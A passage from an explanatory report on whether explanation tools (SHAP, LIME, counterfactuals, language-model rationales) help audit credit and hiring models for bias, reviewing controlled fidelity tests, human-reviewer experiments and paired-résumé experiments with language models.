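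### Finding the reasons for a refusal

The team treated applicants as refused if their predicted default risk was above 10 per cent. For each of 3,000 refused applicants, the team used nine tools to identify the four inputs that contributed most to the refusal, about as many as an adverse action notice would list.

The first check looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on those four inputs. If the model accepted this neighbour, something other than the four inputs must have mattered. The second check changed the four inputs in the applicant's favour and recalculated the risk. If an explanation is good, the model should accept few of the neighbours, and many applicants should pass after the change.

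| How the tool chose four inputs | Large models: neighbours accepted | Large models: pass after change | Logistic regression: neighbours accepted | Logistic regression: pass after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest contributions towards refusal | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

LIME did little better than chance on the large models. It did much better on the logistic regression, which is closer to the straight-line formula that LIME fits, and it beat SHAP there on the second check. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports that lenders have been moving away from using LIME to explain individual decisions.

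Some tools ranked SHAP values by size and ignored their sign, a small programming choice that mattered almost as much as the choice of method. If a long credit history lowers an applicant's risk by 10 points and late payments raise it by 8, such a tool lists the credit history as the main reason for refusal, although it helped the applicant. On the large models, one SHAP tool that ignored the sign had 24 per cent of neighbours accepted, compared with 6 per cent for the worst SHAP tool that kept it. Two of the three LIME tools also ignored the sign, which may explain part of LIME's poor result, but even the best LIME tool had 20 per cent of neighbours accepted.

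Most applicants were still refused after changes to the four best-chosen inputs. In a model with hundreds of inputs, each one has little effect, and some applicants were far above the threshold. The team also asked companies to find changes that would get each applicant accepted within a year. For the large models, the proposed changes often failed unless there were many of them or they were unrealistically big.

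Inputs on a list can also matter only in combination. FinRegLab gives the example of a model that treats late mortgage payments as a strong warning only when the outstanding balance is above $200,000. A notice that lists late payments and the balance separately is correct about both but omits how they interact. The study team could not test the wording of notices because the credit bureau required it to hide some input names from the companies.

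### Accuracy for different groups

Blattner and colleagues averaged these results over all 3,000 applicants, and an average can hide the fact that a tool works worse for one group. Suppose a fifth of refused applicants belong to a minority, and the model accepts 4 per cent of the neighbours of majority applicants and 14 per cent of the neighbours of minority applicants. The overall figure would be 6 per cent, equal to the worst result among the SHAP tools that kept the sign. That would look good, even though minority applicants would get incomplete reasons more than three times as often as majority applicants.

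Such a difference could arise if the model treats minority applicants' data in more complicated ways, or if the tool compares everyone with a reference population drawn mostly from the majority group. An auditor can look for it by running the neighbour check separately for each group. If the auditor estimates applicants' race, the measured difference will tend to be too small, as it is for approval rates.

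### How far the tools agree

Two tools that pass the fidelity checks can still give an applicant different reasons. Pairs of SHAP tools that kept the sign shared an average of 1.8 of their four inputs on the large models and 2.4 on the logistic regression. Pairs of LIME tools shared an average of 0.3 on the large models and 1.1 on the logistic regression.

Some of these disagreements are minor. For example, one tool may name the change in all monthly balances and another the change in store-card balances. When the team sorted the inputs into 14 broad categories, such as credit utilisation and severe delinquency, the SHAP tools agreed on 2.3 of four reasons for the large models. Sorting the inputs by loan type raised agreement to 3.1, but with only four types, even unrelated lists would often match.

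Rawal and colleagues give an example of a more serious disagreement, over why a neural network predicted diabetes for one patient. According to LIME, the patient's body mass index pushed the prediction towards diabetes, but according to SHAP it pushed the prediction away. A third method gave most weight to a measure of family history, which neither LIME nor SHAP ranked first. Counting shared inputs would miss the conflict over body mass index, because it appears in both the LIME and SHAP explanations. Rawal and colleagues therefore also list measures, from work by Krishna and colleagues, that count an input as shared only if it has the same sign or the same rank in both explanations.

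Explanations that differ between models are less worrying. When the same SHAP tool explained the XGBoost model and the large neural network, about 30 per cent of the inputs it named for an applicant were the same for both. A notice has to describe the model that made the decision, so two lenders with different models can properly give the same person different reasons.

### Finding the inputs behind a group gap

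In a separate task, the companies named the ten inputs that contributed most to the gap between minority and majority applicants. To check the answers, the team resampled the applicants so that both groups had the same distribution of a named input, such as the number of bankruptcies, and then recalculated the impact ratio.

For the XGBoost model, equalising one input named by a tool raised the ratio by an average of 0.12, compared with 0.04 for a random input. Equalising the three inputs a tool ranked highest raised it by 0.24, compared with 0.10 for three random inputs. Even random inputs had a noticeable effect because people who are similar on one input, such as number of bankruptcies, also resemble each other in other ways, so resampling to equalise that input also changed much else in the data.

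The best tools considered both how much the model relied on an input and how closely that input was related to race. It made little difference whether they measured reliance with SHAP, LIME or another method. Across the team's four models, the tools that used SHAP beat the random choice in 98 per cent of the tests of single inputs, and those that used other measures of reliance beat it in 88 per cent. Three tools that ignored reliance beat it in only 19 per cent. Two of these changed one input at a time and observed the effect on the gap, which is a common practice among lenders that use logistic regression.

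The second check was less favourable. The team directly changed all ten named inputs, and nothing else, in the direction expected to help minority applicants. For the logistic regression, the average impact ratio rose from 0.57 to 0.84. For XGBoost, it fell from 0.63 to 0.51, and only 4 per cent of the tools' lists produced any improvement. Blattner and colleagues note that in a model like XGBoost, the same change can lower the predicted risk for some people and raise it for others.

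A plaintiff who has to identify a specific practice could therefore overstate what these lists prove. The lists show which differences between the two groups of applicants affect the model's output. They are much weaker evidence that one input produces the gap independently of its correlates.

The lists also became less reliable when the mix of applicants changed. The team built a second dataset in which minority applicants made up about 30 per cent instead of 20. For the large neural network, equalising one named input now raised the impact ratio by 0.10 on average, slightly less than the 0.12 for a random input. The named inputs still did better than random ones on another measure, the gap in average predictions.

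### Removing inputs or searching for another model

Lenders have traditionally reduced disparities by removing the inputs that contribute most to them. Two companies recommended this for the team's models. For XGBoost, one attempt reduced the disparity but made the model much less accurate, and the other reduced accuracy without improving fairness. The hundreds of inputs that remain can still contain much of the removed information, as marital status did for sex in the census model.

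Three automated methods did better. The first trained the model both to be accurate and to keep the gap in predictions small. The second combined this with adversarial debiasing, which usually means training the model so that a second model cannot identify a person's group from the first model's predictions. The third tried many combinations of inputs and settings without using race, and a separate team chose among the resulting models. The table compares the fairest version from each method with the original XGBoost model, when the lender accepts anyone with a predicted default risk below 20 per cent.

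| | Minority approved | Majority approved | Impact ratio | Rise in false approvals, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 56% | 78% | 0.72 | |
| First alternative | 66% | 80% | 0.83 | 7 points |
| Second alternative | 67% | 78% | 0.86 | 8 points |
| Third alternative | 76% | 86% | 0.88 | 16 points |

False approvals are loans to people who later default. All three alternatives pass the four-fifths rule but are less accurate. In general, the automated methods raised the impact ratio by about 10 points and lowered AUC by 2.5 points, about half of XGBoost's advantage over the logistic regression. That loss might have been acceptable under the old Regulation B, but not under a definition that allows no loss of accuracy.

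Methods that use race in training carry a further legal risk, because a court might treat them as disparate treatment. FinRegLab reports that this has made lenders hesitant. When the companies had to search the second dataset without race data, achieving the same fairness lowered AUC by another 1 to 2 points.

The comparison has gaps. Only two companies tried removing inputs from the team's models. Removing inputs from one company's own model made it considerably fairer by one measure, though not by another. The models had not been through the repeated testing and revision that a lender would carry out. Nearly a third of the people in the test data had no repayment outcome, mostly because they had been refused a card. Even so, the results suggest that an auditor should search directly for a fairer model rather than rely on a list of flagged inputs to find one.

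### When measures of faithfulness mislead

Researchers usually call an explanation faithful if it correctly reflects what the model does. Of about 300 papers that proposed new explanation methods, according to a review that Rawal and colleagues cite, one in three tested them only with anecdotes. The most common numerical test changes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the score moves:

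$$\text{PGI}=\text{average of }\bigl|\,m(x)-m(x')\,\bigr|$$

Here *m(x)* is the model's output for a person, *x′* is the same person with the top-ranked inputs changed, and PGI stands for prediction gap on important features. A companion measure, PGU, is based on changing the lowest-ranked inputs, which should hardly affect the output.

The result depends on how the tester changes the inputs. Suppose a model deducts 50 points from anyone using more than 90 per cent of their available credit. For an applicant using 60 per cent, raising or lowering that figure by 10 percentage points has no effect, so credit use looks irrelevant. If the tester substitutes values from other applicants, some will be above 90 per cent and credit use will look important. Rawal and colleagues note that a tester can choose the changes so that SHAP or LIME gets a perfect score. The altered records may also describe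 people who do not exist, in which case the test measures behaviour that never affects a real decision.

Another kind of test compares the explanation with a known answer, usually the weights of a linear model. Such tests can be too forgiving. If one model weights two inputs at 0.7 and 0.3 and another weights them at 0.5 and 0.3, the first input matters 2.3 times as much as the second in one model and 1.7 times as much in the other. An explanation scores the same for both models on measures that check only the order and sign of the inputs. Giving everyone the same explanation also scores well on these measures, because the weights do not vary from person to person.

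Rawal and colleagues propose a measure called AXE that uses only real cases. For each person, it takes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, finds the people most similar on those inputs, and predicts the model's decision from the decisions those people received. The explanation scores well if these predictions are usually right. The neighbour check in the FinRegLab study is similar, and because it also uses real cases, it deserves more weight than the check that changed inputs.

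One study tested PGI, PGU and AXE, which are measures of explanation quality, on ten models trained on data about German borrowers, COMPAS defendants and crime in US communities. Each model based its decisions on race or sex, so the correct explanation was known, but its builders had designed it to mislead SHAP or LIME. A good measure should score the correct explanation above a false one that attributes the decisions to a harmless input. PGI failed for three of the ten models and PGU for seven, while AXE succeeded for all ten. For one model trained on the COMPAS data, PGI scored the correct explanation 0.006 and the false one 0.035, while AXE scored them 0.97 and 0.76.

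AXE gives an explanation a high score if the inputs it names predict the model's decision, whether or not the model uses them. These models did not expose this weakness. If everyone in one district belonged to one racial group and everyone elsewhere to the other, an explanation that named district would score as well as one that named race. An auditor can use AXE to reject a bad explanation, but needs to change the inputs to find out which of two close proxies the model uses.

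A model's owner can make a biased model produce explanations that look unbiased, so an auditor needs access to the deployed model and has to choose the test data independently of the owner.

### Auditing hiring decisions one at a time

Group measures and lists of inputs do not identify which applicants would have had a different result. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a method for finding them. The auditor replaces each applicant's protected characteristics, and any proxies the auditor has chosen, with the values of the advantaged group. The auditor then scores the applicant again and calculates the difference:

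$$\Delta=\text{actual score}-\text{score after replacement}$$

A negative difference means the characteristics lowered the score. If the decision also changes, the method flags it for human review. This extends the simplest test for disparate treatment to proxies.

Barach had no access to a commercial hiring product, so trained logistic regressions as substitutes. The first used US census records and treated an income above $50,000 as equivalent to being shortlisted. It took sex, race and being over 40 as inputs, and its impact ratio for women was 0.08. The second used the COMPAS data, with race as an input, and had an impact ratio of 0.65 for Black defendants.

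In the census test, replacing the characteristics changed 8.0 per cent of decisions. Ranking applicants by the size of the difference in score separated changed decisions from unchanged ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.67 for flagging members of disadvantaged groups. On the COMPAS data, the ranking's AUC was 1.00. Barach defines a changed decision by the same rescoring that produces the ranking, so these results show only that large differences in score tend to go with changed decisions. They cannot show that the method finds discrimination established in some other way.

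The same applies to the saving in reviewers' time. Barach reports that reviewing the 5 per cent of applicants with the largest differences would find 55 per cent of those whose refusals the replacement reversed. But the people whose refusals were reversed make up only 0.9 per cent of all applicants, and the rescoring has already identified them, so a reviewer could find all of them by going straight to that list.

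The census figures also fit poorly with the described design. Giving everyone the advantaged group's values should raise scores or leave them unchanged, yet men scored 7.5 points lower on average after the replacement, and nearly nine in ten changed decisions went from acceptance to refusal. Anyone adopting the method should check which value it substitutes for each characteristic, particularly age, since older workers may be at a disadvantage in hiring but often earn more.

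Barach ranked decisions by the share of each explanation attributed to protected characteristics. This did worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.27, because the share does not reflect how close the applicant was to the threshold. An applicant with a large share might have been refused anyway, and a small share can be enough to change a borderline decision.

The method's own explanations can also be incomplete. One woman's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3 after the replacement, a difference of 38 points. The itemised explanation attributed 9.8 points to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race, leaving about 17 points unexplained. The reviewer should rely on the 38-point difference because it comes directly from the model, whereas the explanation comes from a linear approximation.

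Barach acknowledges that the method measures how the model uses its inputs, not causes in the wider world, that it covers only the proxies the auditor gives it, and that a flag is a reason for review, not a finding of discrimination. Reversing every flagged decision raised the impact ratio only from 0.08 to 0.45 for women in the census test and from 0.65 to 0.70 for Black defendants in the COMPAS test. Barach attributes the remaining gap to inputs such as education and working hours, which the method treats as legitimate although they are correlated with sex and race. For a hiring system that does not take race or sex as an input, the result would depend entirely on which inputs the auditor treated as proxies.

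## Experiments with people who read explanations

The controlled tests compared explanations with the models they describe. In practice, a loan officer, recruiter or judge reads the explanation and decides whether to follow the score. Even an accurate explanation is therefore a poor safeguard unless it improves that decision.

Experiments have measured three easily confused outcomes: whether people feel that a decision is fair, whether they can tell an unfair model from a fair one, and whether they make fairer decisions, with smaller gaps between groups in approvals or errors. Someone who distrusts all software will call every model unfair, including the fair ones, and may still follow the models' recommendations.

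### Explanation style and the feeling of fairness

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to judge predictions of reoffending. Each participant read profiles of six defendants from the COMPAS data and rated, from 1 to 7, whether the software had made its prediction fairly. The software was a logistic regression with race as an input. Some participants saw a version trained on the raw data, and others saw one trained on data adjusted to reduce racial bias. The adjustment changed the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036.

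Each participant saw one of four styles of explanation. Two described the model as a whole, listing either the weight of each input or how often people with each characteristic had reoffended. The other two described the individual case, using either a counterfactual explanation or the outcomes of the most similar past cases.

Two of the six defendants would have received a different prediction if their race had been different. Dodge and colleagues call this disparate impact, although in US law it is closer to disparate treatment. Participants rated these two predictions as less fair than the others. Based on the published test statistic, this difference accounts for roughly 40 per cent of the variation within participants, a large effect. Counterfactuals exposed the problem better than lists of weights did, but that advantage accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation. Participants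 also rated the adjusted model as fairer than the raw one, so their ratings reflected a real difference between the models.

The ratings also depended on what participants already believed about race. A third of them considered it a fair or neutral input and did not rate the raw model as less fair, so a counterfactual that named race gave them no reason to object. The experiment did not measure effects on decisions, because participants made their own prediction before they saw the software's and never revised it.

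### A protected input and its proxy

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) measured both ratings and decisions. They analysed responses from 350 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, who each predicted whether 20 loan applicants would repay on time. Participants saw a model's prediction, five facts about the loan and borrower, and either the applicant's gender or their university, which was sometimes a women's college. The researchers had trained the models to favour men. In every set of ten applicants, the model predicted that three of five men and two of five women would repay, so the predicted repayment rate for women was 0.67 times the rate for men.

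Some participants also saw a bar chart of each input's contribution to the prediction. After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. Some of those who saw universities also learned how strongly each one was correlated with gender. The table shows the changes that followed, with an asterisk marking those that were statistically significant by the team's test.

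| What changed | Rating of the model's fairness (1 to 5) | Women predicted to repay | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender shown: chart added | −0.89* | −13 points* | −0.13* |
| University shown: chart added | +0.11 | −7 points* | −0.10* |
| University and chart shown: bias disclosed | −0.43* | +7 points* | +0.10* |
| University and chart shown: bias and correlation disclosed | −0.66* | +10 points* | +0.16* |
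| University shown, no chart: bias and correlation disclosed | −0.42* | +8 points | +0.06 |

Participants became harsher towards women whether the chart included gender or university, but they noticed the bias only when it included gender. They seem to have found reasons in the chart to accept the prediction. Some wrote that applicants from women's colleges had not gone to a good college, a judgement that matched the model's weights.

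Disclosing the correlation helped participants see the problem whether or not they had the chart, but it significantly changed decisions only for those who had the chart. For them, it mostly offset harm that the chart had done. Participants who had the chart and both disclosures reached a ratio only 0.03 higher than those who had neither chart nor disclosure, and that difference could be due to chance. The gains from disclosure are also uncertain because everyone received some disclosure before the second set of applicants, so practice, or a survey question about gender asked between the two sets, may have contributed.

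The charts raised measured accuracy by 4 points when participants saw gender and by 2 points when they saw university. But the researchers had built a link between gender and repayment into the data, so participants who followed the bias scored better. A lender that judges its reviewers against biased historical records could likewise reward them for agreeing with the model.

### Overriding right and wrong recommendations

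An unfair model still gets many cases right, so a reviewer has to know which recommendations to reject. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether people can do this with 600 Prolific participants. Each read 14 short biographies, decided whether the person was a professor or a teacher, and earned a small payment for each correct answer. Software recommended an answer for each biography. It was right in eight cases, and in the other six it mistook female professors for teachers or male teachers for professors.

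A third of participants saw only the recommendation. The others also saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the words that mattered most. One group saw explanations from a model that used job-related words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other group saw explanations from a model that used words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "wife". Both models gave the same 14 recommendations.

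Participants who saw gendered words rated the software's fairness at 2.54 out of 5, against 3.53 for those who saw job-related words. That difference is reasonable if they were judging the use of gender, but not if they were judging results, since the two models made identical errors. People who infer a model's results from the words it uses could also overrate the fairness of one that relies on neutral-looking proxies.

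People who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52 per cent of recommendations, and those who gave the highest overrode 31 per cent. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an article from the University of Texas, reports that highlighting gendered words instead of job-related ones raised overrides by 4.5 percentage points. But participants who saw gendered words rejected significantly more correct recommendations than those who saw no explanation, and the ratio of helpful to harmful overrides did not improve in either group.

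Accuracy was 59.5 per cent without explanations, 56.9 per cent with job-related words and 58.0 per cent with gendered words. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57.1 per cent.

Without explanations, participants mistook 41 per cent of women professors for teachers, compared with 22 per cent of men professors. Gendered highlighting cut that gap from 19 points to 10, partly because participants misclassified more of the men. Job-related highlighting widened it. Gendered highlighting made decisions fairer by the standard of equal error rates, although participants were no better at finding mistakes.

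### Newer experiments

Explanations can also leave out the input that decided the outcome. *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) describes an experiment in which online participants chose between pairs of job candidates in three rounds of 20, with software recommendations only in the second round. Whenever a man and a woman competed, the software favoured the same sex. Half the participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, such as that the other candidate would have been recommended with a higher score for education. These explanations never mentioned gender, and they were false because a better score would not have changed the recommendation.

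Eight of the 294 participants whose answers passed the quality checks reported noticing systematic bias. That may be an undercount, since the question was open-ended and optional. Participants followed about 70 per cent of recommendations when the candidates were similarly qualified, and the explanations made no significant difference.

In the third round, people who had seen no explanations leaned towards the sex the software had favoured, while people who had seen them leaned the other way. This difference explains about 7 per cent of the variation and is based on 130 participants, the only ones who had compared equally qualified candidates both before and after using the software. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations provoked resistance. Even if the reversal is real, it only replaces a bias against one sex with a bias against the other. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment by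 Wang and colleagues with the opposite result, in which explanations made decisions less fair even after participants lost access to them. Neither lasting effect is certain enough to base a review process on until someone repeats these studies.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers asked 48 US participants on Prolific to grant or deny parole alone, with AI recommendations, and with both recommendations and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The order of these conditions varied between participants. On average, a participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates differed by 26.6 points without help, 16.7 with recommendations alone and 11.1 with recommendations and the chart.

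However, participants made 8 decisions without help, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart, and the researchers ignored the direction of each difference. Chance produces larger differences when there are fewer decisions. A participant who is right 60 per cent of the time for both groups, close to the actual average, would show an average difference of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The apparent improvement could therefore come entirely from the number of decisions. Daish and colleagues concluded from an earlier simulation that the unequal numbers would not matter, but this calculation suggests otherwise.

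The charts were also randomly generated and the recommendations were balanced across groups, so the experiment could not test whether people correct a biased model. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias shown on the chart 65 per cent of the time and its direction 60 per cent. They rated the system's usability at 65 out of 100 with the chart and 73 without it.

### From volunteers to professionals

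Professional experience did not solve the problem in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one candidate from each of 12 pairs. The candidates were real people who had earlier done an arithmetic task or played a game about repaying money. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen candidates had performed.

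About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Both AI groups saw LIME-based plus and minus signs beside each characteristic, so a user of the generic AI could see a minus sign beside a woman's gender.

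The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI from discriminating. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. Because both AI groups saw explanations, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of explanations, but it shows that a warning and a visible penalty for being a woman were not enough to prevent discrimination. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

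Human review can still help. Kaya (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters produced fairer lists by gender than the AI alone. More deliberation by recruiters was associated with fairer results. The study did not test explanations, so it suggests that time and attention matter whether or not recruiters see them.

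These findings apply better to people who review individual cases than to trained auditors. A recruiter, like the volunteers in these experiments, sees one or two candidates at a time and may never see the totals. An auditor can count thousands of decisions, and would have found the bias in Kuhl and Bush's experiment with a simple table of recommendations by sex. An auditor with query access can also test a suspicious explanation by changing the inputs.

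The problem with proxies is more likely to carry over to auditors. Knowing that a model penalises certain universities does not help an auditor who does not know which ones are women's colleges. Training may make auditors more careful, but these experiments did not test that. An audit report should therefore list each important input's correlation with protected characteristics next to its attribution.

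Experiments also last an hour or less, while reviewers may use a tool for years. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes research by Stevenson in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back, a second change that a single session would not have shown.

### Human oversight as a legal safeguard

European law relies heavily on such reviewers. The GDPR provides for human review, and Article 14 of the AI Act, which has been deferred along with the other high-risk duties, requires human oversight to prevent or minimise risks to fundamental rights. *Better Together*, an article on oversight under the act, notes that the Court of Justice has also linked fairness to human intervention, in *SCHUFA* and in a case on airline passenger records.

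The legal task is harder than the volunteers' tasks. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that an overseer of a hiring system would have to consider EU discrimination law, which depends heavily on context, and could not simply adopt the developer's statistical measure of fairness. To judge whether a decision is biased, the overseer also needs some idea of what the unbiased decision would have been, and an attribution provides neither this nor the legal standard.

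Warnings alone, such as those Wisconsin requires with COMPAS scores, look like a weak safeguard. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, telling participants about the model's bias without showing them a chart had no significant effect on their ratings or decisions. Judges may respond differently from volunteers, but relying on such a warning would require evidence that it influences judges.

*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a Parliament Magazine article by researchers, argues for making such evidence compulsory. In the researchers' own experiment, people did not learn over several rounds to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how it worked. The article also cites successes, including British child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice.

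An employer or lender could test its reviewers by mixing past cases with known outcomes into their normal work. For each protected group, it would count how many wrong recommendations the reviewers overturn and how many right ones. The number of overrides alone is a poor measure, because reviewers who reject recommendations at random would look vigilant.

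## Experiments with language models that screen résumés

Some employers now have a large language model, such as GPT or Claude, read résumés first. These programs learn from large amounts of text and respond to written instructions, called a prompt. They can recommend whom to interview and write out reasons, so an auditor gets an explanation without running an attribution tool. Experiments can check whether those reasons are true.

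### The paired-résumé experiment

In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar experiment on 14 language models. Each model read 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name, and answered yes or no to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

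Only pairs with different answers carry information about the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap in callback rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. McNemar's test asks whether chance could split the 1,396 differing pairs so unevenly:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|953-443|-1)^2}{953+443}=185.6$$

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

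Because the profiles are otherwise identical, the experiment isolates the effect of the name, which is close to the legal question in disparate treatment. It can also detect differences that an impact ratio would hide. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91 per cent of all candidates, so its impact ratio was about 0.98. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes a team that turned to paired experiments because its impact ratios were too imprecise to support strong conclusions.

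The experiment cannot show how real applicants fare, because they also differ in education and experience. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, had nine general-purpose models score about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs, with names removed. The models' lowest impact ratios by race ranged from 0.640 to 0.809, compared with 0.957 for a specialised hiring model. All the researchers work for Eightfold, which sells the specialised model.

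Those ratios compare the best and worst of seven groups and do not adjust for qualifications. GPT-4o's 0.774 is the ratio of Native American to Asian applicants, while its ratio between Black and white applicants was 0.96. A model could treat both résumés in every matched pair identically and still produce such gaps, which fall under disparate impact.

### Adding a real employer to the prompt

A paired experiment tests a model together with one prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed how much the prompt can matter. They took real résumés from information technology workers and added names and pronouns suggesting a Black or white man or woman. They tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash), replacing Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one condition. They also tested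 four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B and Gemma-3 27B).

Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another prohibited both favouring and penalising historically disadvantaged groups. With a simple prompt, these instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero.

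Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points, and the three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap averaged over the four instructions was 12 points, and some single combinations reached 15. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

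Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected the diversity language on Meta's page of causing the gap, but deleting it made little difference. An audit that used only the simple prompt would have missed these effects.

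### Cues that survive anonymisation

Removing names works well when the name is the only cue. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Japanese-format résumés under male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a 10-point scale. Telling the models to disregard gender barely reduced this gap, while removing the name eliminated nearly all of it. However, GPT-4o refused 42 per cent of requests after a privacy filter replaced the names.

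Real résumés contain cues other than names. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the résumés and added a line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The open-weight models favoured candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The colleges may also differ in prestige, although the researchers chose them to be broadly comparable.

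Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested subtler cues in Singapore. They wrote 100 anonymous résumés for real job advertisements and made 40 variants of each, adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to suggest that the applicant was a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. The 18 models tested included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4 Fast. The models chose between a variant and the plain résumé in one task and scored each résumé separately in the other.

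The models could identify ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from languages, and gender from activities and hobbies. Chinese and Caucasian men generally did best, and Malay and Indian candidates did worst. In the head-to-head task, the best and worst groups' win rates differed by an average of 6.5 points.

A robotics club might be a legitimate advantage for some jobs, so Tan and colleagues ran a test that changed only the languages. The Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models. None of the advertisements required a language, although a Singapore employer might still value Mandarin. The cues were deliberate stereotypes, so the gaps measure how sensitive the models are to them, not how much discrimination occurs in practice.

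Tan and colleagues also ran every test with and without asking the model for a two- or three-sentence rationale. With the rationale, the average gap between the best and worst groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the head-to-head task and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the scoring task. But the gap narrowed for nine models and widened for nine in the head-to-head task, and narrowed for eight and widened for ten in the scoring task. These splits are too even to show that rationales make bias worse, but the results give no reason to expect rationales to reduce it.

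Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, which comes from a 2024 thesis and tests older models (three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral, Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4). Neither asking for reasons nor including a statement about diversity reliably reduced bias, but asking for reasons made the models between 15 and 40 per cent less likely to hire a candidate. An auditor who asks for reasons from a system that normally answers yes or no is therefore testing a different decision process.

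### Why the studies disagree about direction

The age of the models explains some of the disagreement. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white and male names, but none of the later models significantly favoured either. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black-sounding names by 3.0 points, Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant racial or gender gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they first tried to train bias out of their models, and that later models settled near neutrality. That account rests on a single model from 2023. Gerszberg and colleagues tested models of a similar age and found that, overall, they were 14 per cent more likely to hire women than men.

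The result also depends on which outcome is measured. Most of the models that preferred to hire women in that study also offered them lower pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. Every model gave men higher average estimates, by 1.0 to 2.8 per cent. GPT-4o-mini, acting as an ordinary recruiter, gave men 899 dollars more, although it was more likely to call women back in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

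Part of the salary gap came from wording. Keita and colleagues' male versions used phrases such as "technical lead" where the female versions used "people manager". When both versions used the same phrases, a male name, title and pronoun still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

Tan and colleagues' results may differ because they used indirect cues and a different country's ethnic groups. Indirect cues alone do not explain the difference, since the college line was also an indirect cue and the results with it favoured Black candidates.

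Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested newer models, including three commercial ones (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two open-weight ones (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). They varied names in hiring, lending and medical triage, and asked the models for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests.

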